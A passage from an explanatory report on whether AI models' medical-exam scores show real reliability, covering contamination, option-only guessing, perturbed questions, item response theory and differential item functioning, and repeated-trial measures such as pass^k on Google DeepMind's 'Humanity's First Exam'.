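This allows disputes that nobody outside the companies can settle. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes one from 2026. A paper in Nature Medicine found that general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on popular medical tests than specialist tools, including OpenEvidence. The company behind OpenEvidence replied that the tests weren't reliable enough, and its first complaint was contamination. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it may have been right.

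### Why a new exam can still be familiar

A model can't have memorised an exam written after its training ended. Narayanan and Kapoor used dates in this way when they compared GPT-4's results on older and newer programming problems. But examiners base some new questions on existing material, which the model may have seen in training.

*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, searched the internet for problems resembling those in that year's contests. It found possible matches on a public question-and-answer site for at least six problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Some may be only loosely similar, but a model could still have learned a method from one of those discussions and used it on a supposedly new problem.

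People who write medical exams probably have even less room to vary their questions. They have to ask about heart attacks, diabetes and drug interactions every year, and there are only so many sensible ways to do so. Students practise on old papers because they know this.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) tried to detect exposure to related material as well as exact copies. On its scale, data a model had trained on consistently scored near 100%, while some related data it had never seen reached 60%. So a model can be partly familiar with questions it has never seen, and a new exam ensures only that it hasn't trained on the exact questions.

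Some familiarity is useful in the clinic, because many patients ask common questions and a model that has seen thousands of them should answer them better. The risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor saw in the bar exam, is that practice on old exam questions may help a model with new exam questions more than with the job.

### Getting answers from the options

A multiple-choice exam also shows the correct answer next to a few wrong ones, and students learn to use this. They distrust options containing "always" or "never", and when stuck, they look for the one that sounds most like an exam answer.

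To study this in models, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ called the Glianorex for their paper *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*. A physician sketched its anatomy, hormones and diseases, and two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each expanded the sketch into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The models then wrote 488 four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam. No test-taker could have learned the answers beforehand, because the organ doesn't exist.

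Two physicians answered a sample of 100 questions and got 27% right, about the same as guessing. The language models, which hadn't seen the textbooks either, averaged 64%.

Griot and colleagues then removed the questions and showed one model, DeepSeek-V3, only the four options. It still chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70% when the questions were included. Its choices didn't differ significantly in length from the other options, so it wasn't just choosing the longest. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes favoured an answer because it was highly specific or looked like something examiners would write. It also reasoned from real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones, and made up facts about the Glianorex.

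The model scored 46.5% when given the four answer options without the question, so the score must come largely from patterns in the options. A doctor who meets an unfamiliar autoimmune disease should start from what she knows about the others, but she couldn't do that without seeing the question.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a real licensing exam. Language models wrote the questions, and a model may recognize patterns in another model's writing more easily than a physician can. Exam boards have committees that revise their questions, and they run trials to find bad ones. The physicians also said they had guessed, so they may not have looked very hard for clues. A model with a high score on the Glianorex may still have real medical knowledge, but some of its correct answers on a multiple-choice exam may not be evidence of that knowledge.

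### Changing questions the model got right

If a model used medical knowledge to answer a question correctly, it should still answer correctly when the question is presented differently. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Matching is not Reasoning* with eight models and four sets of medical questions, including questions for Steps 2 and 3 of the US licensing exam.

The five large models were OpenAI's o1, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B, QwQ 32B, and a version of Llama 70B trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The other three were o1-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, and a reasoning version of that model. On the original licensing questions, o1 scored 92% and the plain Llama 8B scored 55%.

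For the main experiment, Wen and colleagues tested five large models on a sample of 100 questions that all five had already answered correctly, and eight small models on a separate sample that all eight had already answered correctly. They asked every question five times and took the majority answer, which should remove most random slips. Then they made three kinds of change.

Researchers shuffled the answer options and, in a harder version, also increased their number to 26. Most of the large models kept giving the correct answer, although those without special training in reasoning did somewhat worse with 26 options. The small models did much worse even after shuffling alone. This suggests that the small models had often memorised an answer's position or otherwise relied on the original layout.

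Next, Wen and colleagues turned each question into a true-or-false one by proposing an answer and asking whether it was correct. Most of the large models could still identify a right answer while the other options were visible. When those options were removed, o1 and QwQ became much less consistent, even though both had been trained to reason at length before answering. The small models did better on the true-or-false questions than on the shuffled ones, so they apparently had more medical knowledge than their answers after shuffling suggested.

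The last change matters most to a clinic. Wen and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above", and every model still often chose a wrong answer. In another version, they left "None of the above" off the list too, and told the model to reply with it if no listed option was right. Most models did so less than 40% of the time, although the models had all answered the original versions of these questions correctly.

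One explanation is that the models had partly been choosing the best option available. That works in an exam, where one option is always right, but a patient's problem may not be on any list. However, the clinic's patients won't send lists of options, and a model that picks badly from four wrong answers might do better when it can write freely or say that it doesn't know. Wen and colleagues used the multiple-choice format throughout, so their results don't show whether it would.

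Their sampling probably makes the models look better, because a question that five or eight models all get right is likely to be easy. A bigger problem is that no people took the altered questions. Wen and colleagues expect that people would generally do well on them, but accept that human answers aren't perfectly consistent either. They would expect many people to become inconsistent too if an examiner added "None of the above" and left the correct answer in place, because of test-taking habits. The study shows a serious weakness in the models, but without a group of doctors for comparison, it can't show how much worse they are than people.

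The eight models are also old, so it would be a mistake to apply the 40% figure to a product on sale at the end of 2026. The method is still useful, especially now that many models score close to the maximum on the original questions, and anyone can make these changes automatically by following fixed rules. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* takes a similar approach with 16 models, altering licensing questions that each model had first answered correctly.

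### Five questions about the clinic's 95%

The clinic can put the same checks to its vendor:

1. Who is the comparison group? The 795 correct answers come from four exams, for doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists. Those professions take separate exams, so the total has no natural norm group, and the clinic should ask for the medical result on its own. That exam ranks doctors who want to begin specialist training. In January 2025, 13,711 of them competed for 9,007 places, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*. A model that came first would have beaten doctors at the start of their specialist careers, which tells the clinic little about how it compares with experienced ones.

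2. Is the vendor selling the model that got the score? García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, reasoning effort and instructions, and the vendor's figure comes from the best of them. They ran each combination once. With 839 questions, chance in the choice of questions alone could move the figure by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The clinic needs the result for the exact version and instructions that its patients would use, including how the model did on questions with images.

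3. Could the model have seen the questions? The exams took place in January 2026. A model that had finished training by then can't have memorised them, so the vendor should give the date on which its training data ends and confirm that the model couldn't search the web during the test. This still leaves similar questions from earlier years. The clinic's own doctors could write fifty new ones based on recent patients, with identifying details removed, and see whether the score holds up.

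4. Could it have guessed from the options? Always picking the longest option would have scored 34.6% on these exams, compared with 25% for random guessing among four. So there were some clues, but that simple rule falls a very long way short of 95%. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also found no clear link between such surface clues and the questions that the models got right.

5. What happens when the right option is missing? The vendor can take 100 questions that its model answered correctly, remove the correct option from each, and tell the model to say so if none of the others is right. A sample of that size would easily reveal a failure like the one that Wen and colleagues found, since a true rate of 40% would normally show up as something between 30% and 50%. The vendor should then ask the same 100 questions with no options at all and have a doctor mark the replies.

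## Checking whether people and models find the same questions hard

If the vendor gives good answers to all five questions, the clinic knows that its model got about 95% of some new questions right, but not which ones it missed. Two test-takers can get the same total by missing very different questions. If patients mostly ask simple questions, the clinic would much rather have a model that misses only hard ones.

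Exam boards have long compared groups of people question by question, and researchers have begun to compare people and models the same way. Some of their findings are more encouraging for the clinic than readers might expect from the argument so far.

### When a question works differently for two groups

An exam has measurement invariance if a test-taker's chance of answering each item correctly depends only on ability, and not on which group the test-taker belongs to. In symbols, for every item:

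P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". Invariance doesn't require the groups to do equally well. If models simply had more ability than doctors, they would do better on every item, and one list of item difficulties would still describe both groups. Invariance fails when an item is harder or easier for one group than that list implies. The Rasch formula then needs an extra term:

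P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty − shift)))

The shift is how much harder an item is for a model than for a person of the same ability, so for people it is 0. A person with an ability of 2 answers an item with a difficulty of −2 correctly 98% of the time. If the item's shift for models is 4, a model with the same ability answers it correctly only half the time.

Test designers call this differential item functioning, or DIF. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths question that requires advanced reading. Pupils who are still learning the language will miss it more often than native speakers who are just as good at maths, because the question also tests reading.

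Sühr and colleagues point out in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that psychologists check for invariance when they move a test from one human population to another, and that nobody can assume a test will carry over from people to models. They also describe a weaker property, metric invariance, which requires each question to reflect the underlying trait equally strongly in both groups but allows it to be easier for one of them. Metric invariance wouldn't be enough for the clinic, which wants to know which questions are harder for the model than for a doctor.

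### Two test-takers with the same total

Imagine an exam with 20 easy items (difficulty −2), 20 medium ones (difficulty 0) and 20 hard ones (difficulty 2). Anna and Ben both get 47 right. Anna misses only hard items, while Ben's mistakes are scattered more or less at random:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 20 | 7 | 47 |
| Ben | 16 | 16 | 15 | 47 |

In the Rasch model, the ability estimate depends only on the total score, so Anna and Ben both get estimates of about 2. But on easy questions, Anna will make no mistakes, while Ben will get one in five wrong.

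Test designers can spot Ben with a misfit statistic such as outfit. Outfit is the average over all items of (x − P)² / (P × (1 − P)), where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of a correct answer under the Rasch model. Winsteps' *Fit diagnosis* gives its expected value as close to 1.

For a wrong answer, the calculation simplifies to P / (1 − P), which equals exp(ability − difficulty). For a correct answer, it is the inverse, (1 − P) / P. On an easy item, Anna and Ben's ability is four units above the difficulty, so a wrong answer adds e⁴, or about 55, to the sum. A correct answer, the likely result under the Rasch model, adds about 0.02. On a medium item, a wrong answer adds 7.4 and a correct answer 0.14. On a hard item, either result adds 1.

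Anna's sum is 23, which gives an outfit of 0.4. Ben's is 270, which gives 4.5, and his four easy misses account for 218 of it. In *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, Linacre treats values between 0.5 and 1.5 as productive for measurement. Anna's value is slightly below that range because her answers follow the expected pattern too closely, and Ben's is far above it because his answers depart so much from that pattern. Linacre also warns that just one or two answers may cause a high value. On this exam, a single miss on an easy item would raise the outfit by 0.9.

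A related statistic, infit, gives less weight to items far from the test-taker's level, so it is less sensitive to the misses on easy items that would worry the clinic most. Anna's infit is 0.7 and Ben's is 1.6.

Neither statistic catches every unusual pattern of answers. Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, compared several patterns of answers to 16 items, each with eight correct. A test-taker who missed the easiest item and got the next eight right had an outfit of 3.8. Another got the four easiest right, missed the next four, got the next four right and missed the four hardest. That pattern suggests a gap in the test-taker's knowledge, but its outfit was an ordinary 0.9. A model that knew nothing about one medium-difficulty topic could also have a normal outfit.

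### Chatbots and students on the same tests

Researchers first tried this on chatbots to catch students who were cheating. Ben Sorenson and Ken Hanson of Florida State University used the Rasch model on chemistry exams. On some attempts, according to the university, ChatGPT got every easier question wrong and every hard question right. The version tested was GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) gave three somewhat newer chatbots a school chemistry test and part of a university entrance exam. One of their four measures counts pairs of items where a test-taker missed the easier one and got the harder one right. Anna has no such pairs and Ben has 184. All three chatbots had more irregular patterns than the students on both tests and all four measures.

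Those measures show that a test-taker's answers are odd, but not which questions are responsible. To find those questions, Zeinfeld and colleagues tested each one for differential item functioning (DIF). They had results from 931 students on the 22-question chemistry test and from over 4,800 people on the entrance exam. They ran six chatbots 20 times each. Three were from 2024, and the others were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

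For each question, Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the test. Suppose 90% of the students and 50% of the chatbots get the question right. The odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 for the students and 1 to 1 for the chatbots, so the odds ratio is 9. Test designers already call a ratio of 2 large. The researchers used two methods. One sorts test-takers into bands by score. The other fits an equation that predicts a correct answer from the score, the group (student or chatbot) and the combination of the two, so it can also detect an advantage that grows or shrinks with ability.

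They then checked both methods 50 times, each time replacing the chatbots with randomly chosen students. Any difference a method found between these students and the others was a false alarm caused by noise. The first method often raised false alarms. The second raised none on the entrance exam, and most of its false alarms on the chemistry test came from three questions that were bad at separating strong students from weak ones.

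These are the chemistry questions that the second method flagged and two subject experts then discussed:

| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | 97% | 67% |
| 14 | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 12 | 56% | 87% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | 37% | 80% |

Questions 6 and 7 use diagrams of particles in a solution that omit some details students know to fill in. Questions 14 and 15 involve gas calculations and depend on careful reading. The chatbots did better on questions where students tend to fall for a common misconception, such as the idea that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions.

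Nearly all the students got these questions right, and the chatbots often got them wrong. But the averages mix the 2024 models with newer ones, and Zeinfeld and colleagues report a wide gap in ability between the two generations. The newest models may therefore do much better on these questions than the averages in the table. Twenty runs of one chatbot are also not much like twenty students. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, which makes it easier to find a plausible reason.

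### The Spanish specialty exams

The vendor's figure comes from a study that compared people and models on the same questions, so the clinic can look at that comparison directly. García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with neutral instructions and with instructions to act as an expert. That makes 12 configurations. The one that got 795 of the 839 questions right (94.8%) was GPT-5.2 at its highest effort with neutral instructions. Its results varied a good deal between the four exams:

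| Exam | Best configuration overall | Average candidate | Correlation between human and model difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.5% | 67.7% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 90.5% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 92.4% | 55.2% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 97.1% | 65.6% | 0.38 |

Candidates lose marks for wrong answers, so they skipped some questions, while the models answered every one. The candidates' figures therefore leave out skipped questions. On the medical exam, the model got one of the 203 questions wrong. Teachers agreed with the official answer on only 97% of those questions, so when a model makes this few errors, some of them may be faults in the exam.

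García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared difficulty on the 828 questions for which they had complete results. For each question, they calculated the share of candidates and the share of the 12 configurations that answered correctly. They then ranked the questions by each share and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.45.

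The models' near-perfect scores would keep that figure low even if people and models found the same questions hard. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so about four-fifths of the questions are tied for easiest in the models' ranking, and the data can't separate them.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated the correlation they should expect if the same questions were hard for both people and models. The simulation took each question's difficulty from the candidates' results and gave all the models the same extra ability, just enough to match their actual average score. Over 2,000 runs, the typical correlation was 0.63. In 95% of the runs it fell between 0.59 and 0.66, and in none was it as low as 0.40.

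The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right, but the actual number was 147. Adding terms for guessing and for how sharply questions separate test-takers didn't change the conclusion.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that a model is just a very able candidate, but it doesn't prove that people and models differ in some deeper way. The 12 configurations are four models with different settings, and related models probably tend to make the same mistakes. A simulation of this kind normally treats each answer as an independent draw, so it could predict a closer match than 12 such similar configurations would produce. The study also had only totals for the candidates, not each person's answers, so a proper DIF test wasn't possible.

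There was no question that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong. The simulation also produced none, because models this strong would rarely fail an easy question even if the same questions were hard for everyone. The result is therefore no evidence that people and models are alike, but it is still reassuring for the clinic. The models averaged 72% on the tenth of questions that candidates found hardest and 100% on the easiest tenth.

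### Wrong answers and images

When the models chose a wrong option, it was usually the wrong option that candidates had chosen most often. This happened in 63.7% of 672 errors, compared with the 33% expected if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. If they had picked each wrong option as often as candidates did, the figure would have been 64.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. This may mean that models and people share some misconceptions, or just that some wrong answers look more plausible to anyone.

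The models, however, were much better than the candidates at avoiding popular mistakes. On 147 questions, more candidates chose a particular wrong answer than chose the right one. (The previous group also happened to have 147 questions, but only 77 are in both.) Candidates averaged 24% on these questions. The models averaged 80% on them and 96% on the rest. So when a doctor checking a model's answers disagrees with it on one of these questions, the model is more likely to be right.

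García-Hidalgo and colleagues also had two Claude models judge whether the wrong answers could harm a patient. One flagged 16 of 253 (6.3%) and the other flagged 27 of 231 (11.7%). The models often disagreed, and no clinician checked their judgements, so the clinic can't use either figure as an estimate of risk.

Questions with images were harder for the models. On the medical exam, where the models could see the images, they got 89.9% of these questions right and 96.6% of the others. On the nursing and pharmacy exams, where the researchers gave them only the text, they got 71.2% of the image questions right and 95.1% of the others. Some of the image questions they got right probably didn't need the image. These comparisons involve just 24 image questions each, from different exams, so they can't show how well the models understand images. A clinic whose patients send photographs of rashes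 should test that separately.

These results come from one year's exams and one run of each configuration. A model that happened to get a question right might get it wrong the next time, and the study gives no way to tell how often. Changing the instructions moved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average, but that doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if asked the same question twice.

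### American and Cambridge exams

A larger comparison gives similar results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models four sets of questions whose difficulty for people was already known. The sets came from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), Cambridge's English reading tests, and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. The models ranged from Llama 2, already old by then, to GPT-5.

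Li and colleagues treated the models as if they were a class of 21 students and used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for that class. They compared the result with the difficulty for people. They also looked at the third of questions that people found hardest and the third that people found easiest:

| Exam | Questions | Correlation | Hard for people, but over 90% of models correct | Easy for people, but under half of models correct |
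|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The medical questions that people found hardest were only slightly harder for the models. Of the hardest third, 70.4% were solved by over 90% of the models, compared with 75.6% of the whole set. This may be partly because a rare disease is hard for a student who has never seen a case, but no harder than a common one for a model that has read about both. Some of the models may also have trained on the questions.

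The last column matters most for the clinic, and it goes against the idea that models often fail on questions people find easy. Of the roughly 220 medical questions that people found easiest, there were none that most of the models got wrong, even though some of the models were weak. In the other sets, the share of such questions was never above 1.3%.

But the clinic is buying one model, and this column counts only the questions that most models get wrong. If each of the 21 models got a different 5% of the easy questions wrong, the column would still be close to zero, because 11 or more models would rarely miss the same question.

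In the Spanish results, the easiest tenth contained about 83 questions, and none of the 12 configurations missed any. A model that got one easy question in fifty wrong would have had about an 80% chance of missing at least one. One perfect score could be luck, but 12 are hard to explain that way, even allowing for how closely related the models are. The best models of late 2025 therefore probably made very few mistakes on easy multiple-choice exam questions.

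### A way around near-perfect scores

If most models get most questions right, comparing right and wrong answers reveals little about which questions are harder for them. Researchers can get more detail from the probability that a model gives to the correct option. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 99% on one question and 60% on another gets both right, but the second was presumably harder for it.

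*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used this method on questions from the USMLE and from the PANCE, the American exam for physician assistants. The probabilities matched human difficulty better than right and wrong answers did, but the match was still weak. The best correlations were about 0.33 on the USMLE and 0.39 on the PANCE, and they came from mid-sized models rather than the largest. The weak match therefore isn't just a result of models scoring full marks.

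Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, made a similar comparison with 18 freely available models. Correlations were highest on Cambridge reading questions for intermediate learners, at 0.32 to 0.56. They were weaker in most other subjects and negative on some American history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, meaning that models were more confident about the questions children found harder.

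Some studies find a closer match. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-3.5 put questions in nearly the same order of difficulty as people, with a correlation of 0.87. In their own study, the researchers gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 15-question test on subtracting fractions, and the correlation was only 0.24. It rose to between 0.86 and 0.90 when they told the model which skills each imaginary pupil had and hadn't learned. This may be useful to test designers, but it doesn't show which questions are hard for the model itself, because they had told it what to get wrong.

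A clinic that wants to know which of its patients' questions a doctor would find easy will have to ask its own doctors, because models don't predict this very well either. When Li and colleagues asked models to predict how hard USMLE questions were for people, the average correlation was 0.13, and GPT-5 reached 0.36. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate the difficulty of questions on a reading and writing test, apparently because most of them were easy for it.

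### One easy question that a strong model kept missing

A model that gets few questions wrong can still get those wrong very consistently. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a 21-question physics test on relative motion. On one question, 87% of first-year students chose the right answer, while GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of its runs.

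The cause was a flaw in the English translation that the model saw, so it would be unfair to conclude that GPT-5.2 couldn't do physics that most first-year students can. But patients' messages are full of odd wording, and a colleague who gets a confusing message will often work out what the sender meant. A model that misreads a phrase may misread it every time a patient uses it, while a doctor's mistakes are more scattered, so they are less likely to affect so many people in the same way.

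In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which models scored children's short written answers. Some of the tasks that human markers found easiest were the hardest for the models. Marking is a different task from sitting an exam, but it may be closer to what the clinic needs, because the model has to understand what somebody meant by an imperfectly written message.

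### How much a weak correlation should worry the clinic

A weak correlation between human and model difficulty doesn't measure danger. If a model answered every question correctly, there would be no way to rank the questions by how hard it found them, and that wouldn't be a problem. A model that missed the 40% of questions that people find hardest would have a strong correlation but be useless to the clinic.

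The correlation matters because it affects how well doctors can guess where a model will go wrong. Suppose the clinic's doctors check the model's answers only on questions they would find difficult themselves. In the Spanish study, the 10% of questions that were hardest for candidates accounted for about 40% of the models' errors. Checking those questions would be worthwhile, since they contain about four times their share of the errors. But the doctors would miss the other 60% or so, on questions they had thought safe to leave unchecked.

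It also affects whether the clinic can infer success on easy questions from success on hard ones, as examiners do with people. That inference is shaky for models, so the clinic shouldn't use it to fill gaps in the evidence. On the exams that researchers have checked, though, strong models mostly do get the easy questions right, and the clinic can believe this because the researchers tested it directly.

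That evidence covers only questions worth putting in an exam, so even the easiest third of the USMLE consists of medical questions that some students get wrong. None of these studies would detect a failure on an everyday task that no examiner would think to test.

Besides the total score, the clinic can still ask the vendor for the subject of every question the model missed, the model's wrong answer and the share of human candidates who answered correctly. The vendor should supply these from several runs rather than one. A list of misses on questions that 90% of candidates got right would be a bad sign at any overall score. But a very good model makes too few mistakes to show a pattern. If it misses one in 203 medical questions, it would take about 10,000 questions to collect 50 mistakes.

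## Testing easy tasks repeatedly

An exam candidate answers each question once. That is usually enough for a person, but a language model can give a different answer when asked the same question again. It writes its reply one piece at a time, normally choosing each piece partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely piece.

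The vendor's model missed 44 of the 839 Spanish exam questions. A single run can't show whether it always gets those 44 wrong or has about a 5% chance of getting any question wrong. If it took the exam again, its total would be close to 795 either way, so a test designer would be satisfied with the consistency of the score. But it would miss all of the same 44 questions again if its gaps were fixed, and only about two of them if its errors were random.

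The clinic would want to know whether the model's errors come from a fixed gap or from random slips. It can look for a fixed gap and avoid using the model there, but a random slip could affect any patient, including one whose question the model answered correctly during the trial.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run a task several times report the results in two ways, with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If the model has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect another, then:

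pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that is right 97% of the time will almost never fail four times in a row, so its pass@4 is above 99.99%. Its pass^4, the chance that it is right all four times, is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 89%. Its pass^16 is 61%.

Pass@k is a sensible measure when a person or program can check the attempts and keep a good one. A programmer can have a model write four versions of a function, then test each and throw away those that fail. A patient who asks a model a medical question gets one reply and probably doesn't know enough to tell whether it is right.

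Pass^k is more relevant when a job has many steps that all have to go right. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors add up. At 97% per step, the chance of finishing without an error drops below one half at the 23rd step. Booking an appointment might take five steps, so the clinic would notice these failures more in a model that handles whole referrals than in one that only answers questions.

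### When errors cluster

The 89% and 61% figures assume that every task is equally risky. Real tasks aren't, so pass^k has to be worked out for each task separately and then averaged. Here are three imaginary models that all get 97% on a single attempt:

| Where the errors fall | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% chance of error on every task | over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 30% chance of error on one task in ten, none on the rest | 99.9% | 92% | 90% |
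| Always wrong on 3 tasks in 100, never on the rest | 97% | 97% | 97% |

For a given single-attempt score, pass^k is lowest when errors are spread evenly across tasks. The more the errors cluster on particular tasks, the closer pass^k comes to the single-attempt score.

A higher pass^k isn't always better, though. The model in the bottom row has the best pass^16, but it will never get some tasks right, however many times it is asked. Its lower pass@4 shows this, which is a good reason to ask a vendor for both figures.

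If the messages were like the tasks in the test, all three models would give about 30 wrong answers to 1,000 messages. Evenly spread errors would go to 30 patients with nothing in common, but errors clustered on the same tasks might all go to people asking about the same blood thinner. That is worse for those people but much easier for the clinic to discover and fix.

### Easy tasks in 2024

In a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether several families of language models had a level of difficulty below which people could trust them. Questions that people found easy tended to be easy for the models too. But the larger models, including those trained further to follow instructions, had no range of easy questions on which either they made no errors or the people supervising them could reliably spot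 the errors.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a data researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, said the paper found that bigger models do better on hard tasks but become less reliable on simple ones. The narrower finding that no range of easy questions was free of errors is more useful for the clinic, because it means a supervisor can't assume that simple messages are safe to leave to the model.

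The paper couldn't cover the newest models of its day, so Zhou and colleagues also compiled a document of dozens of examples from later ones, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe the examples as anecdotal, and such a collection can show that failures happen but not how often. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert said that having users correct the errors would not solve the problem, because people rely on models too much and can't recognise wrong results.

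Those models are now very old, and the strong models of late 2025 shared almost no failures on easy exam questions. But until recently there was much less evidence about tasks too simple to put in an exam.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of such tasks, on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions for experts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which new models had made elementary mistakes. From these and other sources they built a pilot set of 500 prompts, and used it to list 23 simple skills, such as counting objects, identifying colours and following a rule exactly. They then wrote new questions for each skill.

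The finished exam has 544 prompts covering 20 of the skills. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. By Rojas's count, 316 prompts include an image and 228 are text only.

The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout but need the same reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains the main measure, family pass^4. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four attempts at each of the four prompts. If p₁ to p₄ are its chances of success on the four prompts, its chance of clearing the family is:

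(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴

This is strict. A model that always answers three of the prompts correctly and gets the fourth right 80% of the time has only a 41% chance of passing the family.

Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search, code or any background instructions. There are 15 ways to choose four answers out of six, and the usual estimate of pass^4 is the share of those 15 sets in which all four answers are correct. If one of the six answers is wrong, only 5 of the 15 sets contain only correct answers, so the estimate for that prompt falls from 100% to 33%.

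Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but 80.5% to 92.4% on whole families of prompts, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. On families, Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon got 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, according to Faisal, and the weakest model got 18.6%.

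The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4, the matching figure for succeeding at least once, and even the weakest model scored above 98%. So the models could do nearly everything in the exam, but not every time. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two figures the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

The range of scores helps people choose between models that all look excellent on one attempt, but small differences may be luck. There are only 136 families, and the four prompts in each tend to succeed or fail together. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by drawing whole families at random, with repeats, 10,000 times. For a score of 92.4%, the margin should be roughly 4 or 5 points either way.

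### Where the wrong answers were

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts and got all sixteen answers right in 92.4% of the families. If its errors had been spread evenly, the second figure would have been about 70% (0.978 to the 16th power). Its wrong answers, about 72 out of 3,264, must therefore have been concentrated in a small share of the families. This resembles the middle row of the table of imaginary models, where one task in ten is risky and the others are safe.

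Many of the risky tasks were visual. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for another 23%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with errors on text. This makes sense if the model misread the image to begin with, for example by seeing four mugs instead of five, because its reasoning would then start from the wrong count.

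Some of this was to be expected, because 58% of the prompts included images. Allowing for that, a prompt with an image was still about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as one without, or more. A clinic whose patients only send text can therefore expect fewer failures of this kind than the overall scores suggest. A clinic that lets patients photograph a pill box or a home blood pressure monitor has more reason to worry, because reading a number off a small screen is the kind of task this exam tests.

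Thirteen families of text prompts test whether a model can follow a restriction that goes against what it would naturally write. This is relevant to clinics too, which often give staff instructions like that, such as never to mention a diagnosis in a reminder that a relative might read. Only three families test ordinary arithmetic, so the exam is a weak test of whether a model can work out how many tablets make up a dose.

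Kelly and colleagues left out conversations and tasks with tools so that the results would reflect the model alone. A product that can run a small program to count or add may do better than its underlying model did here, but it may do worse if it has to keep track of a long exchange with a confused patient.

### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

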